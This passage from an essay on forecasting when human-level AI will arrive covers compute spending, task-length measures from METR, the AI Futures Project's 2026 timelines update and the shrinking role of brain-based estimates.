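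Dettmers's argument about cost has fared better. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would spend $725 billion on capital projects that year, 77% more than in 2025. They cannot keep increasing their spending at that rate for long. If it levels off, training computation will grow only 30% to 40% per year, as chips get cheaper. A tenfold increase would then take seven to nine years instead of less than two, though better algorithms could make up for some of this slowdown. The two years Dettmers allowed run to the end of 2027, so it is too early to say that he was wrong about hardware.

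He did think AI was useful. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of people's code and text, and that AI had generated more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*.

### How current forecasters work

Forecasters can now measure what AI does instead of guessing from brains what it might eventually do. One common measure is the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. Astral Codex Ten used such data from the evaluation group METR to judge which of Cotra's horizons were realistic. The comparison is rough, because Cotra's horizon was how long a model waits for feedback during training, while METR's is the length of the tasks it can do afterwards.

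The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, now bases its forecasts mainly on how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributing forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development greatly. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. In the update, the forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

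Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already accelerating Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the work.

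This evidence bears much more directly on the question than a count of synapses does. If AI makes researchers faster, and faster research produces better AI, the speed of that cycle determines the date. But the evidence concerns only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. AI may also be best at well-specified tasks. On Epoch AI's much vaguer task of inventing a training method, models did far worse than people had. A forecast that moves by two years on such evidence could move back just as quickly, but anyone will be able to check it by the end of 2027.

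Estimates based on the brain now play a small part in this work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, earlier praised Cotra's model but replaced her anchors with his own estimate of the computation human-level AI would need. The brain is still a rough check on such an estimate because it shows that general intelligence is possible with limited hardware and experience.

Comparisons with the brain can also help estimate how many copies of a human-level AI the world's computers could run. Byrnes's estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* is relevant to how quickly such an AI could spread once it existed, but not to when someone will build it. For AI systems that already exist, even this use of the comparison is unnecessary, because their owners can measure how much electricity they use.
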